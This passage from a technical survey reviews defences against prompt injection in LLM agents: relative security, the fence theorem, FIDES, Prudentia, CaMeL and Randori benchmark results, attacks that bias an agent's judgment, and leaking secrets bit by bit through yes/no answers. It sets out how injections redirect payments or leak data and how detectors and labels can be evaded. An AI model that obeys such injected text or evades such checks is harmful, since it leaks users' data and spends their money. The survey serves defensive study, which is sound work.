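Endorsement and declassification require someone to decide in advance which exceptions to allow. Dongol instead takes the exceptions from the task itself, using relative security, a notion from research on processors. Modern processors run some instructions speculatively, before determining whether the program needs them, and attacks such as Spectre exploit this to leak data. A program is relatively secure if speculative execution leaks only what the program would also leak when run in order.

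Dongol compares two agents that follow the same plan, fixed before either reads any untrusted text. A monitor checks both agents' tool calls against the same rules. The model in the real agent may obey injections, but the model in the reference agent never does. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can tell two sets of private data apart by sending it some input, the attacker can also tell them apart by sending some input, possibly a different one, to the reference agent.

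In Dongol's example Meeting Reply, the assistant answers meeting requests from anyone. An attacker writes "send your calendar" in an email that is not a meeting request, and the assistant obeys. The user did not authorise this, but the assistant is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar from the reference agent by sending a genuine meeting request.

In Reset Code, the assistant also holds a private reset code, and the attacker's email tells it to include the code. The reference agent never sends the code in reply to an email, so this assistant is not relatively secure. The result for Meeting Reply therefore applies only to the injection in that example.

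Allowing a different input for the reference agent creates a loophole. Suppose an agent accepts a guess at a secret and replies whether it is right. For any two possible secrets, guessing one distinguishes it from the other. An injection that makes the agent send the entire secret therefore passes the test, although the reference agent reveals only one bit per run. Dongol closes the loophole with a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the reference agent's input may depend on the attacker's input but not on the secrets.

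The fence theorem gives a simple way to achieve relative security. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. In one example, a user asks for a summary of an email that tells the agent to fetch a web address containing the user's account number. The monitor revokes the fetch tool when the agent reads the email, so it refuses the call without any visible sign. If the monitor revokes the tools even slightly after the read, the model can act in the gap.

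Dongol proves in the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant that the fence works for every plan, whatever text the model treats as an instruction. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model obeys. It covers attackers who see the contents and order of messages but not their timing. It compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between reads, so a secret that changes that number can leak undetected.

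The monitor also blocks the plan's own calls. If an injection could make the agent send email, the monitor must revoke the email tool at the first read, and the assistant in Meeting Reply could no longer answer anyone. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor. A monitor that refuses every call satisfies relative security, just as an LLMbda program that never finishes satisfies TIPNI, so neither property shows that an agent can complete its task.

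Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. This leaves out the ordinary agent loop and, by the same reasoning, a planner that decides step by step, as in FIDES. Dongol's formal model also leaves out tools whose replies depend on the query, such as a search engine run by the attacker, and injections that cause harm without leaking anything. For example, if an email makes an agent pay a fixed sum to the attacker, relative security does not count the payment as a leak, because it is the same whatever the user's private data.

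## What isolation costs, and what happens when an agent must act on what it reads

An agent that refuses every tool call can satisfy a security theorem, so researchers also count how many tasks a protected agent completes. Most use AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four suites: workspace, travel, banking and Slack. It also has 36 injection tasks, each defining a goal for the attacker.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

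Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o in 2025 and averaged the results over five runs. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against a basic, unprotected agent and none against FIDES with policy checks. With the checks off, 21 succeeded against FIDES because its planner could still open a variable, read the injection and follow it. AgentDojo's automatic scoring gave somewhat higher totals, partly because it counted some calls that the policy had blocked.

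The result of zero depends on correct labels. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's injections target it. A company deploying an agent can't label fields this way because it has no list of the injections its agent will face.

The percentages of tasks completed, with no attack under way, were:

| Suite | Basic agent, no checks (GPT-4o) | Basic agent, checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES, checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES, checks (o1) |
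|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the suites, the checks cut the basic agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES brought it back up to 50%. The travel suite was an exception. Many of its tasks use tools that the policy allows even after the agent has read untrusted text, so the checks did not lower the basic agent's completion rate there, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used the variables better and raised the FIDES average to 61%. With o1, the basic agent averaged 84% without checks and 44% with them.

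Many of the remaining failures are intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues class about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks as data dependent, which means the correct tool calls depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks.

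Some of the successes were lucky. In one task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner saw a large payment amount, which had a trusted label, and changed the password without opening the payment's untrusted description.

### Newer models and harder tasks

GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reran FIDES with newer models, including GPT-5. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner receives the labels and policies and can take them into account.

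They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to protected agents. Those comparisons set a protected agent that could never ask for permission against an unprotected agent whose every call went through. Real products, such as GitHub Copilot, ask the user before consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the approvals that each agent needed. The GPT-5 results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals used in completed tasks |
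|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with label checks, asks if a check fails | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES, asks if a check fails | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia, asks if a check fails | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The basic agent completes 72.3% of tasks, the same share it would complete with no protection. Prudentia matches that figure without asking the user anything, so protection now barely reduces task completion on this benchmark. But Kolluri and colleagues reused the policies from the 2025 tests, and those policies do not check where a payee's account number came from.

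Prudentia also costs more to run than the basic agent with label checks. With GPT-4o, it cost an average of 3.9 cents per task in both banking and workspace, compared with 0.4 cents and 1.0 cent for the basic agent. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce these costs.

Isolation interferes least with an agent's work when the task does not depend on what the agent reads. In WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, the user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post. Prudentia blocked every attack in WASP and needed no approvals. With every model, it also completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent, because the injections no longer diverted the planner from the task.

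Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only six tasks among AgentDojo's 97 in which an agent must change its plan, a narrower category than Costa and colleagues' data-dependent tasks. Li and colleagues wrote 60 new tasks that all require replanning and include a helpful third-party instruction, such as a note on a checkout page to log in first. Unprotected GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks. CaMeL completed none with any of the four models in the main comparison, including GPT-4o, because it writes its program before it can see such instructions. The test is harsh on CaMeL, since the agents were told not to ask the user for confirmation. Li and colleagues did not test FIDES or Prudentia.

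Another difficulty with CaMeL is easy to fix. The model writes a program to process the tools' outputs before it has seen any of them, so it needs to know their formats in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL reaches reasonable completion rates only if the tool descriptions include these formats, and that developers have to add them only once.

AgentDojo also cannot test an injection that lies dormant until a later request, because it resets the agent after each one. *SPA* (2026) therefore extends the benchmark to series of requests.

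### CaMeL and Randori on the banking suite

Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with Randori, an agent they wrote in the LLMbda calculus. Randori's model writes a plan and tests it on a simulated bank until it works, and the agent then runs the plan on real data. The plan may endorse untrusted values, but the model must write these endorsements before the agent reads any real data.

The banking suite has 16 user tasks and 9 injections, and Garby and colleagues ran everything three times. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, the results were:

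| Agent | Runs completed | Rate, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 66.7% ± 23.4 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 37.5% ± 26.6 |
| Randori, label checks on | 36 of 48 | 75.0% ± 18.9 |

The intervals are wide because there are only 16 different tasks. They do not show that Randori is better than CaMeL without policies. Even the intervals for Randori and for CaMeL with policies overlap slightly, but this does not rule out a real difference.

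Randori also enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and some of its advantage comes from endorsement. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. They did not report this test for GPT-5.2. CaMeL with policies completed 18 runs with MiMo-v2.5, so endorsement does not explain all of Randori's advantage over CaMeL.

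To measure security, Garby and colleagues divided the 144 pairings of a user task with an injection into two groups. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file that the plan for the user's task would never contain. For example, if the user wants a summary of recent transactions, the plan includes no payment for an attacker to redirect. A plan fixed in advance normally defeats these attacks without any labels. In the other 47 pairs, the plan already contains the tools the attack needs, so labels and policies have to stop it.

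Over three models and three repetitions, the attacker succeeded in two of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs. Both successes came with GPT-5.2 in the group of 47 pairs. Randori resisted 139 of its 141 runs with that model in that group, and the 95% interval for the resistance rate is 90% to 99.8%. Even if Randori had resisted every attack on the 47 pairs, the lower end of the interval would be only about 92%.

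These attacks are also too weak to show how much the policies add. With its policies switched off, CaMeL still resisted the attacks in all 141 runs in the harder group when using GPT-5.2, and in 138 when using MiMo-v2.5.

### Paying as a file instructs

Randori's two failures involve the same task and injection. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a request to pay the attacker.

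Suppose the genuine file is a request to pay the electricity company and the forged one is a request to pay the attacker. The files have the same name and format, and the program handles them the same way, so both account numbers reach the payment tool with the same label. A policy based only on labels must therefore either block both payments, which leaves the electricity bill unpaid, or allow both, which pays the attacker.

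Noninterference cannot resolve this, because it requires the payee to stay the same whatever the file contains, and the user has asked the agent to take the payee from the file. Finer labels would help only if the system could tell the honest author from the attacker, for example because the electricity company signs its bills. A list of approved payees would also help. Both remedies rely on information from outside the file's text.

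Garby and colleagues confirm that Randori blocks the attack when it cannot endorse the file's contents, but then it cannot pay a genuine bill either. They think information-flow control cannot handle this case, and report that CaMeL's designers had encountered it too and excluded it from their threat model.

The problem extends beyond payments. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that injections succeed far more often when the user leaves the choice of action to the content the agent reads. They add that people typically leave at least some details of a task to the agent.

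### Corrupted summaries and judgments

An injection can also do harm without changing any tool call. One of AgentDojo's travel injections makes the model tell the user that a certain place is gorgeous and worth visiting. Costa and colleagues do not count this as a successful attack on FIDES, because it neither changes the planner's calls nor leaks anything. They point out that the text still has an untrusted label, so an application could display a warning or withhold the text. But an honest summary of hotel reviews would have the same label and trigger the same warning.

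*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews scientific papers. A submission claims that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field, and the agent gives it too high a score. In another example, planted product reviews lead a shopping agent to a poor purchase. The text in these attacks only has to influence a judgment that the user asked the agent to make, so it need not contain any instruction.

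Qu and colleagues propose a property called Judgment Integrity for such cases. Let q be the user's request, d the material that the agent must read, and J(q, d) its decision. If an attacker adds text δ that is irrelevant to the task, the decision must stay the same:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

Noninterference would be far stricter than Judgment Integrity, which lets relevant content change the decision. It would require the same decision for every possible d, so a reviewer would have to give every paper the same score, which would make the reviews useless. But relevance is hard to determine. Qu and colleagues define irrelevant text as text that would not change a correct reasoner's answer, and no policy check in ordinary code can apply that test. They conclude that CaMeL does not provide Judgment Integrity, because its guarantees cover tool calls and not the quality of the model's reasoning.

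### Yes/no answers and short lists

Restricting the quarantined model to a few possible answers limits an attacker's influence, but the limit applies to each answer separately. If an agent asks one yes/no question about each of 20 emails from the same attacker, the attacker controls up to one bit per answer, or 20 bits in all, which is enough to choose among about a million patterns of answers.

How much harm an attacker can do with those bits depends on how the program uses them. If the agent creates a calendar event for each "yes", the attacker can cause 20 unwanted events but cannot turn the pattern of answers into a new instruction. Secrets are more exposed, because the attacker can combine the answers after receiving them. A six-digit reset code has a million possible values, so 20 well-chosen yes/no answers are enough to reveal it.

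Changing a single bit can also do serious harm. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to look up a hotel's reviews and book a room if the rating is above 4. The quarantined model answers true or false. If a planted review changes the answer from false to true, the agent spends the user's money on a hotel the user would have rejected. The attacker still cannot change the hotel or the dates, because both come from the user's request.

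The potential harm is greater if the question is whether a manager has approved an invoice. The answer is still one bit, but a wrong "yes" could release a payment of any size. Limiting the number of bits reduces how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but it doesn't limit how harmful each outcome can be.

### Asking the user

If labels are not enough to determine whether an action is safe, the system can ask the user, who may recognise the electricity company's account number. In Prudentia, the policy check triggers the question, so an injection cannot persuade the model to skip it. An attacker may still be able to influence what the question displays, and Kolluri and colleagues leave designing a safe display to future work.

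They also warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many approval requests start approving them without reading them. With GPT-5, Prudentia cuts the number of approvals from 52 to about 7, which may improve security as well as convenience.

Part of this reduction comes from asking about data instead of actions. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs, each of which needs a restricted tool. A user who approves each call must answer ten questions. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email once, and then do all ten jobs. But endorsement makes the whole email trusted, so if an endorsed email contains an injection that the user overlooked, the injection can direct later calls. Approving each call separately would give the user a chance to notice the injection every time.

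The experiments do not measure how well people make these decisions. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks, and assumed that a user would stop any harmful call caused by an injection. But someone who has an agent pay a bill to avoid reading it may not know the right account number, and would then have nothing to check the request against.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

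Another way to recover tasks is to label each of the model's replies less cautiously, using only the labels on messages that influenced it. The system then has to work out which messages those are.

The 2024 method by Siddiqui and colleagues regenerates the reply from a subset of the messages, so the new reply contains nothing copied from the messages left out. But the method chooses the subset by comparison with the original reply, which untrusted text may have influenced, so an attacker could still affect which trusted messages the agent uses.

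RTBAS, which Zhong and colleagues published in 2025, estimates influence more directly. According to Costa and colleagues, it uses another language model's judgment and the attention weights of the agent's own model, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Either estimate can be wrong. If RTBAS misses an injected email's influence on the choice of recipient, it labels the recipient as trusted, and the policy check lets the message go out.

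Costa and colleagues mention the simpler option of relabelling a document as trusted once an injection detector has passed it. They caution that relying on detectors and model judgments can weaken the guarantee. If an attacker worded an injection so that the detector missed it, the injection would enter the planner's conversation as trusted text.
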